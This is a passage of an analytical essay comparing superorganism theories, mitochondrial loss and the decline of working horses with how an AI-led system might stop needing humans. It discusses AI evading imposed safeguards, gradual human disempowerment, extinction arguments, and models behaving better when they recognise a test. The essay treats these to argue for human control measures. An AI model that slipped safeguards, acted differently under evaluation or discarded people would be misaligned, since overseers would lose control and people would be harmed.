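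Some cyberneticists, who study control and feedback in machines, organisms and societies, have made the argument more confidently. They wrote before today's AI existed, and they imagined a society linked by computers in which humans still chose the goals.

### People as cells

Turchin had been a dissident in the Soviet Union, so he knew what a society that claims to be one body can do to its members. In 1989, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, he and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn compared society to an animal with a nervous system. Society's body consists of people and the things they make, and language links people as nerves link cells. They predicted that some people would go further and connect their nervous systems directly, forming "super-beings" whose members could live for ever. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)*, which they wrote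 with Francis Heylighen in 1993, leaves open whether the result would be one being or a society of beings.

Turchin and Joslyn saw a conflict between integration and freedom. They thought humanity would reach an evolutionary dead end if it refused to integrate, and also if integration suppressed individual creativity, as under totalitarianism. They tried to resolve the conflict by analogy with cells. Cells that joined into bodies went on metabolising and dividing, and the life of the body arises through those activities. They took the human equivalent to be the creative act of free will, so a super-being would have to preserve it as an "inviolable foundation".

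This analogy supports their view less than they wanted. Cells in a body keep metabolising, but the body restricts when they divide. Most nerve cells in an adult never divide again, and a mature red blood cell can't divide because it has discarded its nucleus. If free choice in people corresponds to division in cells, the parallel would be a person who may choose only when and where the whole allows it.

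They also held that integration "can only be free", and expected only a small part of humanity to want it. The rest would live on as "human plankton", unable to compete with the integrated part, which would ultimately control the universe. If the integrated people began with 5 per cent of the world's resources and their holdings grew 2 per cent a year faster than everyone else's, they would hold about 28 per cent after one century and 73 per cent after two. Joining would still be voluntary, but the choice would look very different in the second century.

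Heylighen (2000), in *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain*, also compared individuals to cells and communication channels to a nervous system, but he was thinking of sponges and slime moulds, whose cells can live alone as well as together. Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, adds that humans, unlike social insects, are genetically ambivalent about social systems. He counts society as living because it produces its own components, whether or not it has offspring, and points out that a childless aunt is still alive. That definition avoids the objection that societies do not reproduce, but it means that his superorganism is not an evolutionary transition in individuality, so the history of such transitions can't show that it will turn out well.

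John Stewart, an Australian writer on evolution, uses that history more directly. His *Evolution's Arrow* (2000) argues that evolution tends towards cooperation on ever larger scales, from molecules to cells, bodies and societies, and that the next step is a cooperative organisation of the whole planet. He acknowledges that organisms progress only in the sense that they compete and survive better. An animal that learned to terrorise others of its kind for food would have progressed in that sense, and he writes that people in tribal societies arguably led happier lives than those in advanced nations.

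| Theorist | Comparison | What protects the individual, on this view |
|---|---|---|
| Turchin and Joslyn | Society resembles an animal with a nervous system | The whole needs people's free creativity, and joining is voluntary |
| Heylighen | Society resembles a sponge or slime mould | A whole with varied, self-directed members copes better with its surroundings |
| Stewart | Society continues the series from cells to bodies | Rules make people gain or lose by their effects on others, and humans set the goals |

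Heylighen, Joslyn and Turchin ran the same project, and Stewart later joined the research centre in Brussels where Heylighen works. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views separately.

Taken together with Hochberg, they make three claims that can come apart:

- The whole becomes more stable.
- Shared reproduction brings the interests of part and whole into line.
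- Integration enlarges what the parts can do.

### Stability of the whole

Complex cells have lasted roughly two billion years and animals more than half a billion, so Hochberg is right that these forms of organisation can be very stable. But a body stays stable partly by disposing of its cells. An adult human replaces about 330 billion cells a day, around 1 per cent of the total, and most of them are blood cells. The tiny worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* makes 1,090 body cells as it develops and kills 131 of them on a fixed schedule. This harms no one, because a cell has no welfare, but a society that kept itself stable by disposing of its members would harm people.

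Human institutions can also last without being good for their members, as serfdom in Russia did for more than two centuries. An arrangement's long life is evidence that its members could not or did not overturn it, which could be because they were happy or because they were helpless.

Lasting success did not require joining a larger whole. Free-living bacteria are older than any complex cell, and bacteria as a group contain about 35 times as much carbon as all animals. Turchin and Joslyn wrote that whatever does not develop perishes, although they had just noted how much single-celled life is still around. Stewart takes the objection more seriously, granting that survival is the ultimate measure of evolutionary success and that bacteria are doing at least as well as humanity by it. He answers that bacteria can't manage matter on the scale of a city or a planet, so they will become less and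 less important unless larger organisations take them in.

Such fates may prove benign over millions of years, but that gives people alive today very little reason to give up their independence unless they already care about having a part in the far future of life.

### How interests come into line

Mitochondria share their host's fitness because they can leave descendants only through the host's reproduction. When the part is a creature with wants of its own, aligning its interests with those of the whole also means dealing with those wants, which can be done in several ways.

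Suppose a woman at first values staying in a large organisation at 4 and leaving at 7, so her interests conflict with those of the organisation, which wants to keep her. The organisation could give her a share of its gains, make leaving ruinous, or change her so that she enjoys staying and dreads leaving.

| What the organisation does | Value she puts on staying | Value she puts on leaving | Staying, by her original values |
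|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Shares its gains | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Closes the exit | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Changes what she wants | 8 | 3 | 4 |

She stays in every case except the top row, and in each of those cases her behaviour alone would look perfectly aligned. Biology has examples of all three methods. Legumes reward useful root bacteria, honeybee workers eat one another's eggs, and a larva's diet makes her a worker before she could want to be anything else.

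Stewart argues that cooperation can flourish without organisms giving up their self-interest if they share the gains, as when employees who develop a product together share the profit or loss. Stewart (2017) extends the idea to a society in which the interests of everyone, including corporations and governments, match those of the whole. Including governments is a strength, because rulers who escape the rules are the usual reason people distrust talk of society as one body.

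Stewart's book proposes a "vertical market" to discipline government. Entrepreneurs would design laws, welfare schemes or pollution rules and sell them to the groups that would benefit. If a majority bought a rule, everyone who benefited would have to pay, and the seller would usually have to compensate anyone the rule harmed. A guaranteed minimum income would give everyone some purchasing power.

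Stewart says this market would serve people's wants whatever they were, so it would have no way to detect that somebody had altered them. He knows how this could happen, since he describes at length how the wealthy use the media, research funding and jobs to make ideas that suit them look respectable. But he treats this influence as a fault that better-informed citizens would correct.

His programme also moves towards changing what people want. He writes that people must learn to find emotional satisfaction in whatever evolutionary success requires. His *The Evolutionary Manifesto* calls this freeing behaviour from the dictates of our biological and cultural past. He means that people should knowingly do this to themselves, which is very different from having it done to them. But they might then raise children who never had the old wants, and for those children the change would be closer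 to what diet does to a larva.

### What integration lets the parts do

Stewart uses the mitochondrion to illustrate the gains from integration. He notes that mitochondria have been to the Moon and back, and will go wherever in the galaxy humans go. But only the astronauts chose to go to the Moon. Their mitochondria had taken on a narrower job inside an organism that acquired the ability to make the trip.

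Heylighen is at his most persuasive when he argues that people in modern societies have gained much more than that. A hermit who has to find food and shelter every day has little time for anything else, while someone who lives among farms, hospitals and railways can choose an occupation, travel and talk to friends abroad. Rules can also add to freedom. Drivers give up the right to choose their side of the road and in return can drive almost anywhere in reasonable safety.

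The traffic code works as an example because it leaves the destination to the driver, and because citizens can change it. If the road system also decided where each car should go, journeys might be even smoother, but drivers would lose the point of driving. So it matters who picks among the new options, as well as how many there are.

Leaving also gets harder. Heylighen expects the superorganism to tolerate dropouts who do no harm, but thinks few people will want to drop out because the benefits of belonging are hard to resist. He is describing a case where life inside improves and life outside stays as good as it was. Life outside can also get worse, when shops stop taking cash, clinics accept only online bookings and nobody nearby knows how to grow food. Heylighen already describes most people as wholly dependent on society for food, water and shelter.

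Why would the whole leave its members any freedom? Heylighen's answer rests on the work of the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The superorganism*, a short page that Heylighen wrote in 2000, cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, which says that a system can control its circumstances only if it has enough different responses to them. In its simplest form,

O ≥ D / R

where D is the number of different disturbances a system meets, R is the number of different responses it has, and O is the number of different outcomes it must put up with. With 1,000 kinds of disturbance and 10 responses, a system can't hold the outcomes to fewer than 100. With 1,000 responses it might hold them to one. Heylighen concludes that a society of identical, obedient members, like the Borg in *Star Trek*, would cope badly, and that a successful superorganism would encourage people to go their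 own way. Even ants find food better, he adds, when some of them stray from the trail.

The law concerns the number of responses, not where they come from. If people are the main source of new ideas, a society that wants to cope has a reason to leave them free. If machines could supply the variety, the same reasoning would favor leaving the machines free to explore. Turchin and Joslyn's argument has the same weakness. They wanted the whole to preserve each person's "creative core" because they considered it the engine of evolution. Both arguments made sense when people had no rivals as inventors, but they protect human freedom only as long as it is useful.

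Heylighen blames totalitarian regimes on individuals or small groups who wanted to keep power and privileges for themselves. He adds that the Soviet system was very different from his superorganism because it lacked feedback. Its planners issued orders with little regard for the results and could not work out how many shoes people needed, and the resulting inefficiency contributed to its collapse. A state with modern sensors and AI could work out that number very well, and could also identify the people who complained. It could therefore have plenty of feedback about what people do without their consent, which requires that they be able to refuse.

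In 2007 Heylighen based much of his optimism on expecting what he saw as an ongoing increase in freedom, individualism and democracy to continue. Freedom House, which rates political rights and civil liberties, recorded more countries getting worse than getting better in every year from 2006 to 2024. Over the same years billions of people came online, much as he had foreseen. This shows that freedom can decline while internet use grows, two trends he had linked, though it doesn't show that networks cause repression. A better safeguard in his paper is people's ability to replace a government that functions badly, which he describes as an advantage over a global market.

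### Judging from the survivors

The record of transitions looks favourable partly because failed partnerships are no longer around to study. Imagine 1,000 partnerships between microbes, of which ten flourish and 990 end with one partner dead or both extinct. Two billion years later, a biologist would find descendants of only the ten successful partnerships, and could not tell from them whether the original odds of success were one in two or one in a million. Hochberg's examples are all great transitions, and an event counts as one only if its products last.

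Some failures are recent enough to detect. Many cicadas depend on two kinds of bacteria that make amino acids missing from their food, and these partnerships are tens of millions of years old. In 2018 Yu Matsuura and colleagues reported that several Japanese cicada species had replaced one of the two, *Hodgkinia*, with a fungus closely related to parasites that kill cicadas. The cicadas came through the exchange well, but the *Hodgkinia* in those species could no longer live anywhere else and died out.

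A study of healthy cicadas would count this as a stable symbiosis, and for the cicada it is. The bias therefore has two sources, since failed partnerships leave no trace and a successful one may have dropped a partner.

Selection among microbes could also work despite a very high failure rate, because there were always more microbes. Humanity is a single population, and a worldwide merger with AI would be a single attempt. Even if it had only a one in ten chance of going wrong, no other human population could make up for the loss if it did.

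This doesn't show how often mergers go badly, which is a good reason to doubt any forecast based on the record, including a pessimistic one.

### Would later people approve?

One reply to these worries is that they express the tastes of people alive today. Later humans might value the new life and find ours lonely. A peasant in 1300 might have been appalled by a city of unbelievers who live far from their parents, yet few people in that city would trade places with the peasant. Turchin and Joslyn expected the integrated persons of the future to differ from us as much as we differ from viruses, and it would be odd to judge such beings by our preferences.

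Rainey's view is compatible with this reply. He said a human beehive would be horrific from the standpoint of people now living. He did not claim that its members would suffer or share his horror.

Another reply is that autonomy has always been partial. Nobody chooses their genes, their parents or their first language, and hardly anyone could survive for long without other people's work. On this view, if a life can be good despite all that, a little more dependence shouldn't spoil it.

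The approval of later people is weak evidence because wants adjust to what is available. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), took the idea from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want something different, which is closer to what Stewart recommends.

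The economist Amartya Sen, in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), described a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only about one widow in forty did. Widows there were among the most deprived people in the community, so Sen did not conclude that they were healthier. They had probably come to expect less, and a government that relied on their answers would have directed medical care to the men instead.

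Not every adapted preference is suspect. Someone who loses the use of their legs may come to love work they had never considered, and it would be insulting to call that contentment false. An adapted preference is suspect if the person would give it up after learning how it had formed and getting a real chance to live otherwise.

The Amish, a Christian community in North America that restricts modern technology, come fairly close to offering such a test. Young people decide as they reach adulthood whether to be baptised, and more than four in five stay. Their approval is meaningful because they can see how their non-Amish neighbours live, but it is less meaningful than it could be because their schooling normally ends at about 14, which makes leaving harder.

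Rainey's qualifier therefore applies to later approval as well as present horror. If the horror is only a fact about present people, the approval is only a fact about later people, and neither is enough to show whether the change is good. But present people have to decide, and they can choose a change that later people could undo, so that both generations have a say. After an irreversible merger, the only people left to consult would be the ones it had shaped.

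The point about partial autonomy is correct, but it doesn't support any further conclusion. People who depend on a baker can go to another baker, and the baker needs customers. Depending on a single system that could do without them, and that also handles their complaints, is different, even if they depend on it just as much.

### One contented life, three standards

Consider a woman of 45 in a town where one AI system assigns housing, supplies food and medicine, and finds people work they enjoy. She has two healthy children. She is cheerful and would say so in private. She could not manage without the system, no other provider exists, and appeals against its decisions go to the system itself.

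From a strictly evolutionary perspective, only her fitness matters, and it is about average for a stable population. It would be the same if she were miserable or if the system kept her cheerful with drugs, and it would be higher if she had a third child she didn't want.

The managed life looks better when judged by experienced welfare. If her days average 8 out of 10, and an independent life, with more worry and worse medicine, would have averaged 6.5, then the managed life is well ahead over the next 40 years, provided the system keeps treating her well.

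Her inability to leave matters even to someone who cares only about how life feels. Suppose there is some chance each year that the good treatment ends, because the system breaks down, changes hands or finds a better use for the resources. If she is trapped, her life then drops to 2 for good. If she could leave, it would drop only to 6.5. Averages over the 40 years come out like this:

| Yearly chance that good treatment ends | Managed, cannot leave | Managed, can leave | Independent |
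|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| 1% | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| 2% | 6.1 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 7.1 | 6.5 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. At rates above about 1.5 per cent a year, the trapped life is worse than the independent one, while the managed life with an exit stays better throughout. Few governments or companies have kept the same policy towards the people in their care for 40 years, so 2 per cent is not a pessimistic guess.

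The woman fails the test of self-government even at 0 per cent. She chooses her meals and her friends, but she has no part in making the rules and could not stop a decision she thought wrong. Letting her leave would help, and so would letting the town vote to replace the system, even if everyone still needed some such system to eat. Self-government in this sense is compatible with a great deal of dependence, so Heylighen could accept it without giving up much of his superorganism.

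The people who set up the town gave up her say in governing it along with their own, before she could object. That remains true even if she never misses it and even if, as someone may reasonably say, she is happy and only philosophers care about self-government.

Her daughter is 12 and would also rate her life at 8. She has never seen anyone run a farm or a clinic without the system. If people in the next valley still did, she could spend a year there as an adult and then decide which life she preferred. Otherwise, no one can find out whether she would still be content after comparing the two.

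## Whether an AI-led system would need humans at all

Mitochondria, livestock and worker ants are all useful to the dominant side, which therefore has a reason to keep them in existence. People who compare humans with any of the three usually assume that AI would also have a reason to keep humans in existence, even when they fear how it would treat them.

An AI-led system might stop needing humans. One group of microbes lost its mitochondria completely, and American farmers got rid of most of their horses in about 45 years.

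### The microbes without mitochondria

*Monocercomonoides* is a single-celled organism that lives in the guts of animals such as chinchillas. Electron microscopy had shown no mitochondria in it, but this was weak evidence, because biologists had overlooked the shrunken mitochondria of several other microbes. Karnkowska, Vacek and colleagues (2016), in *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle*, sequenced its genome and searched for the genes that such an organelle needs.

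Researchers searched some 16,600 genes of the microbe *Monocercomonoides* and found none for importing proteins into a mitochondrion, assembling iron–sulfur clusters in the usual mitochondrial way, or making known mitochondrial transport proteins. They also checked that the method could have found such genes. The same kind of search found unmistakable mitochondrial proteins in *Giardia* and two other microbes with very reduced mitochondrial organelles. In *Monocercomonoides*, it also found many proteins of the Golgi apparatus, a compartment that sorts and ships proteins, although nobody had seen a Golgi apparatus there either.

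The cell gets its usable energy by breaking down sugar and fermenting the products, which needs no organelle. It makes iron–sulfur clusters with a different set of enzymes, the SUF system, which its ancestors acquired from bacteria and which works in the main body of the cell.

Novák, Treitli and colleagues (2023), in *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria*, extended the result to two related gut microbes and dated the loss to about 100 million years ago. They also compared these species with free-living relatives that still have a reduced organelle, which suggests how the loss came about:

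1. A common ancestor of the whole group acquired the SUF enzymes, so its descendants no longer needed the organelle for iron–sulfur clusters.
2. They kept the organelle anyway. In the free-living relative *Paratrimastix pyriformis* its only essential job seems to be supplying chemical groups for a cycle that regenerates the amino acid methionine.
3. One branch moved into animal guts and lost that cycle.
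4. The organelle then had no essential job left, and it disappeared.

The third step is the least certain. Novák and colleagues propose that life in the gut made the cycle dispensable, but the move into the gut, the loss of the cycle and the loss of the organelle all happened on the same stretch of the family tree, so nobody can establish their order. The starting point, an ancestor with mitochondria, is more certain. Some biologists have suggested that this wider group of microbes never had mitochondria, but *Phylogenetic ancestry of Metamonada proteins points to a common origin of mitochondria* (2026) finds evidence against that.

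Replacing one of the organelle's jobs was not enough to make it disposable. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* gives another example, the parasite *Entamoeba histolytica*, which very probably assembles its iron–sulfur clusters outside its reduced mitochondrion and makes no energy inside it. It still has the organelle, probably because it needs certain sulfur compounds from it to form cysts. The same review reports only two well-documented losses of a plastid, the organelle of photosynthesis. In one case a parasite came to rely on its host's metabolism, and in the other the cell already had copies of the plastid's pathways elsewhere.

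If a partner has n essential jobs, and the other side finds a substitute for job i at time Tᵢ, the need for the partner ends at

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

A partner with many jobs can remain indispensable for a very long time after most of them have gone. Its survival therefore doesn't show how close it is to becoming dispensable.

### What happened to working horses

Early industrialisation increased demand for horses. Railways replaced them on long journeys, but total traffic grew so much that the extra short-haul work more than made up for the loss, according to a talk published by the Hoover Institution. The historian David Edgerton, quoted in the blog post *David Edgerton* (2008), puts the number of horses on American farms at 11 million in 1880 and more than 21 million in 1915.

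Railways and steam engines had replaced horses at particular tasks, but the internal combustion engine could replace them at nearly all tasks. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes reassurances from the time, including a 1915 tractor booklet's promise that there would always be light jobs for some horses. That looked right for a while, because early tractors were poor substitutes. USDA's *Horses and Mules*, a table from the national farm census, records that more than 71 per cent of American farms still had horses or mules in 1940. By 1959 only 31 per cent did. Farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.69 million in 1954, when they had 4.1 million horses and mules (Southeast AgNet, 2026).

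The two accounts of this decline best known among people who write about automation are by the economic historian Gregory Clark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007, quoted in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*) gives figures for England, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014, quoted on the blog Afflictor) gives figures for the United States.

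| Figures | Earlier number | Later number | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, working horses in England | 3.25 million (1901) | under 2 million (1924) | more than 38% |
| Bostrom, horses in the United States | about 26 million (1915) | 2 million (early 1950s) | 92% |
| Bostrom's peak with the farm census | about 26 million (1915) | 4.1 million (1954) | 84% |
| The same, five years later | about 26 million (1915) | 2.9 million (1959) | 89% |

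Bostrom's peak is about five million higher than Edgerton's. American farms had roughly that many mules at the time, so he seems to have included them in his 1915 figure. His later figure is too low if mules are counted, since the census found 7.6 million horses and mules on farms in 1950 and 2.9 million in 1959. The population did collapse, but it took longer than he implies. The decline was steepest at the end, when the number fell by three quarters in the 14 years after 1945.

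Economists often answer fears of automation with comparative advantage, the idea that a worker who is worse than a machine at everything can still find employment at whatever they are least bad at, if the wage is low enough. Clark grants that there was always some wage at which farmers would have employed every horse, but horses still lost their work because that wage did not cover their feed. If v is the value of an animal's work and u is the cost of keeping it, comparative advantage implies only that v > 0, whereas owners keep a working animal when v ≥ u.

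Edgerton estimates that at the peak about a third of the farmland in Britain and the United States went to feeding horses. Tractors freed that land for other crops. People also need land, water and energy. If AI lowered the value of human work while data centres and factories bid up the price of what people live on, v and u would move towards each other.

The comparison has a clear weakness, which is that people, unlike horses, own the farms, companies and machines, and can vote to tax them. Horses' owners also decided how many foals to breed. A person with an income from property or the state does not need a wage that covers their living costs. How much this protects people depends on whether they could keep their property and votes once nobody needed their work.

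### A partnership that someone would have to impose

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) goes through the ways cooperation arises in nature and expects that, by default, they would not make an advanced AI system cooperate with people. Reciprocity, in which one party helps another in the expectation of a return, works only while the other has something to give. He points out that humans often cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens. Selection between groups favours cooperation inside a group if the members add to its success, and he thinks groups of AI systems would do better without human members. Kinship would lead AI systems to favour other AI systems, which is consistent with the argument about sterile castes.

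Some unequal partnerships last. Hendrycks gives the example of the algae that live inside reef corals. The algae pass the coral up to 90 per cent of the organic matter they make and receive shelter and raw materials in return, so each partner supplies something the other uses. But he argues that AI would work more efficiently without people, so a lasting symbiosis would need "artificial impositions". Developers could, for example, design systems that function properly only if people are doing well, or that cannot spread without human help. He expects such measures to help for a time, but he also expects AI systems to evolve ways round them eventually.

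How fast that would happen depends on how much the requirement slows a system. If a version without the requirement multiplied 10 per cent faster in each generation than the versions that kept it, and started as one copy in a million, it would make up half the population after about 145 generations, because 1.1 to the power of 145 is about a million. But if inspectors found and removed more than 9 per cent of the unbound copies in every generation, the variant's share would shrink from the start. If the requirement halved a system's speed, so that unbound copies multiplied twice as fast, inspectors would have to remove more than half of them each time. An imposed partnership can therefore last if it slows systems only a little and somebody enforces it, but Hendrycks is right that it would not maintain itself.

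Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, doubts that natural selection acts on AI as strongly as Hendrycks supposes, because today's systems have no regular source of new variation, no large populations of variants and nothing like generations that are born and die. The biologists who warn of evolvable AI would answer that future systems may have all three.

Estep argues that people do for AI most of what theorists feared AI would do for itself. Companies protect their models from interference and theft, raise money for chips and energy, and keep improving the models' abilities. He writes that current language models have no fixed goal of their own and hold their users' goals as a river holds water. Control could still pass to AI gradually, because AI's owners hand it over in pursuit of something else.

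Hendrycks's conclusion still holds under this different mechanism. Even without mutation or inheritance, a manager who wants to cut costs has a reason to remove people from a process when they slow it down. For the same reason, it is doubtful that humans could avoid irrelevance just by continuing to merge with AI, as Estep proposes. If the human half of a merged pair contributes nothing, a competitor without one has lower costs.

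### Institutions that stop depending on people

Jan Kulveit, who studies AI alignment at Charles University in Prague, and five co-authors apply a similar argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, buying and protesting, and partly because these institutions need people to function. A company that pays too little loses its workers, and if a government goes too far, its soldiers and officials may refuse its orders. Kulveit and his co-authors think this dependence on people has mattered more than is generally realised, and that it will weaken as AI takes over the work people do.

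Most national income in rich countries still goes to workers, who spend it, so production follows what ordinary people want. If machines did most of the work, income would go to their owners, and more production would serve other machines and companies. People now write, share and drop ideas, so an idea that makes its followers miserable has some difficulty spreading. It would not face that difficulty among AI systems that write for one another. A state that collected its taxes from automated firms and policed its streets with automated systems could ignore its citizens at much less risk.

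These changes would also make one another worse. Companies that no longer need workers can spend money on politics, and a state that depends on those companies for revenue will hesitate to regulate them. When one institution fails, the usual remedy is pressure from another, but here all of them would be failing for the same reason. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose influence over their future even if no AI system rebelled and no single decision caused the loss.

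Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected when the paper came out. He doubts that such an outcome is likely if developers solve the narrower problem of making each AI system do what its user intends, at little extra cost. People would then have capable AI assistants that could notice the drift, explain it and help them stop it. He worries more about a small group using obedient AI to seize power, which would call for different precautions.

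The disagreement is about whether good advice is enough. Suppose a hundred competing firms would each prefer that all of them keep people in charge, but any firm that does so alone loses a tenth of its profits to the others. A perfectly loyal assistant would advise each firm to automate. It could also propose a binding agreement, which AI might make much easier to draft and monitor, but somebody would still need the power to enforce it. Greenblatt's objection is therefore strong early on, when people hold most property and positions of authority, and weaker after they have gradually lost these over several decades.

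Rich countries spend more on pensioners than on almost any other group, even though pensioners produce little. This is poor evidence that states would look after a population in which hardly anyone works, because pensioners vote and every worker expects to become one.

Countries that live on oil are a closer analogy, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing many people. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made this comparison in 2025 and called it "the intelligence curse". The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011, after following countries over long periods and finding no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway found its large oil fields in 1969 and stayed a democracy with generous public services. It already had strong parties, courts and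 unions, and it put much of the money into a fund that parliament oversees. So an institution can keep serving people after it stops needing their taxes, and it probably helps a great deal if they secure their rights first. But Norway still needs people to staff its hospitals and army, and an automated state might not.

### What AI needs from people in 2026

At present AI would stop without people. The question is how many separate jobs they do for it and how long each will last.

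Software work has changed fastest. Estep cites Anthropic's report that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This figure is the company's measure of its own product, and it does not show how much of the research Claude does, since people may still decide what to build, which experiments to run and whether a result is believable. Anthropic says that it does not yet have a system able to design its successor alone, but that one could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

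Physical work is changing much more slowly. According to Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model in 2024, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 processors. That is nearly eight a day, and most came from hardware. Software dealt with almost all of them, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times. But software cannot yet replace a failed part. If a tenth of the processors in an abandoned data centre failed each year, half would have failed in under seven years, and the power supply would probably fail long before that.

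Data centres depend on power stations, the grid, mines and chip factories. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine contains roughly 100,000 parts from a long chain of suppliers. Robots do some of the work in these industries. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, or roughly one for every 770 workers worldwide. Most of them repeat a few movements in a fixed place. Factories installed about 540,000 that year, hardly more than the year before. If installations doubled every year from then on, it would take nine years to reach one robot for every ten workers. Better AI could make each robot far more useful, but somebody would still have to build the robots.

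The law also reserves certain roles for people. In most countries an AI system cannot own property or sign a contract in its own name, and courts in the United States and Britain have ruled that it cannot be named as the inventor on a patent. These rules create only a weak dependence on humans. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law might let an AI system run a limited liability company with no human members. Even if it doesn't, one person willing to sign documents could provide legal standing for a very large operation.

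Finally, AI depends on people for direction. A language model starts work when a developer or user gives it a task. Nothing in physics or economics requires this dependence, and companies already sell agents that work for long periods on broad instructions.

The durations below are rough guesses, and the research row and the physical row are the ones most likely to be wrong.

| What people supply | How long AI may need it |
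|---|---|
| Writing software | Largely over at some of the companies that build AI |
| Choosing and judging research | Perhaps only a few more years |
| Power, chips, construction and repairs | Probably ten years or more, unless robots improve very quickly |
| Legal standing | As long as legislators insist on it, though a few people could supply it |
| Direction | As long as developers build systems that wait for it |

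By the rule that the gut microbes followed, the need for people lasts as long as the slowest row. That gives humans considerable time, but an AI-led system might need only a small share of them, whereas a cell needs the mitochondria it has and a farmer who wants more eggs needs more hens. ASML and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, together employed about 130,000 people at the end of 2024. If the whole supply chain behind AI required 50 million workers, that would be about 0.6 per cent of humanity. Those workers could bargain hard, but everyone else would have to rely on those workers' goodwill, or on votes and property.

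Humans can also lose influence well before they stop being needed. In 1940 most American farms still used horses or mules, but a farmer who also had a tractor could manage if a horse went lame. Likewise, a strike by people whom AI can partly replace would have less effect each year, even while some of them were still needed.

### Care without need

Natural selection doesn't preserve a part because it was useful in the past or might be useful later. When an organelle loses its last function, the genes that maintain it become a burden, and the lineage eventually loses them. People, however, can design a system to serve people whether or not they are useful to it, just as a hospital treats patients who will never repay the cost of their care.

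Horses show that a dominant group can keep another group it no longer needs. Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* reports that American farms had 3.7 million horses and related animals in 2002, up 19 per cent in five years, and that a survey that included animals kept off farms put the number of horses at 9.2 million in 2003. The counting methods differ too much for a precise comparison with 1959, but owners were clearly keeping millions of horses that no longer did draft work.

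Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. A page on the book's website, *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, responds to people who find the survival of horses reassuring. It argues that the remaining horses survive because people like them, and that even fewer would have survived if people could have had artificial horses that were cheaper, more convenient and more affectionate. It adds that a fall of 80 per cent or more in the human population would be the worst event in history, whatever happened to the survivors.

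Someone who keeps a horse for the pleasure of riding has a reason to replace it if an artificial horse gives a better ride, but an owner who cares about a particular old horse has no such reason, and will pay the vet's bills after it can no longer carry a rider. An AI system that valued conversation, gratitude or approval from humans would be like the first owner, since it could find or make a more convenient source of all three. For people to be safe without being needed, designers would have to make a system that valued people for their own sake, and on terms those people could recognise as their own.

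Developers have had some success in shaping how models treat people, but it is unclear whether this would last if AI systems no longer needed people. Nearly all the evidence comes from a period in which helping people is also what gets a model trained, sold and used. During that period, a system that cares about its users will behave much like one that pleases them only because it benefits from doing so. The difference would first appear when pleasing people no longer benefited the system, which is when a mistake would be hardest to correct. Researchers could look for the difference earlier by giving models control of simulated settings in which people use resources and contribute nothing, then observing how the people fare. However, a model that recognised the test might behave better than it otherwise would.

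Dependence on people also corrects errors, which good intentions alone do not. A factory owner with mistaken ideas about what workers want finds out when they leave. A system that did not need people could act on slightly wrong ideas about their good for a century and lose nothing. Its makers would have to replace that signal with deliberate measures such as elections with real consequences, several competing providers, and human control over power supplies and the release of new versions. These are artificial impositions in Hendrycks's sense, so someone has to pay for them and keep enforcing them, and they are easiest to set up while AI still needs people to keep it running.
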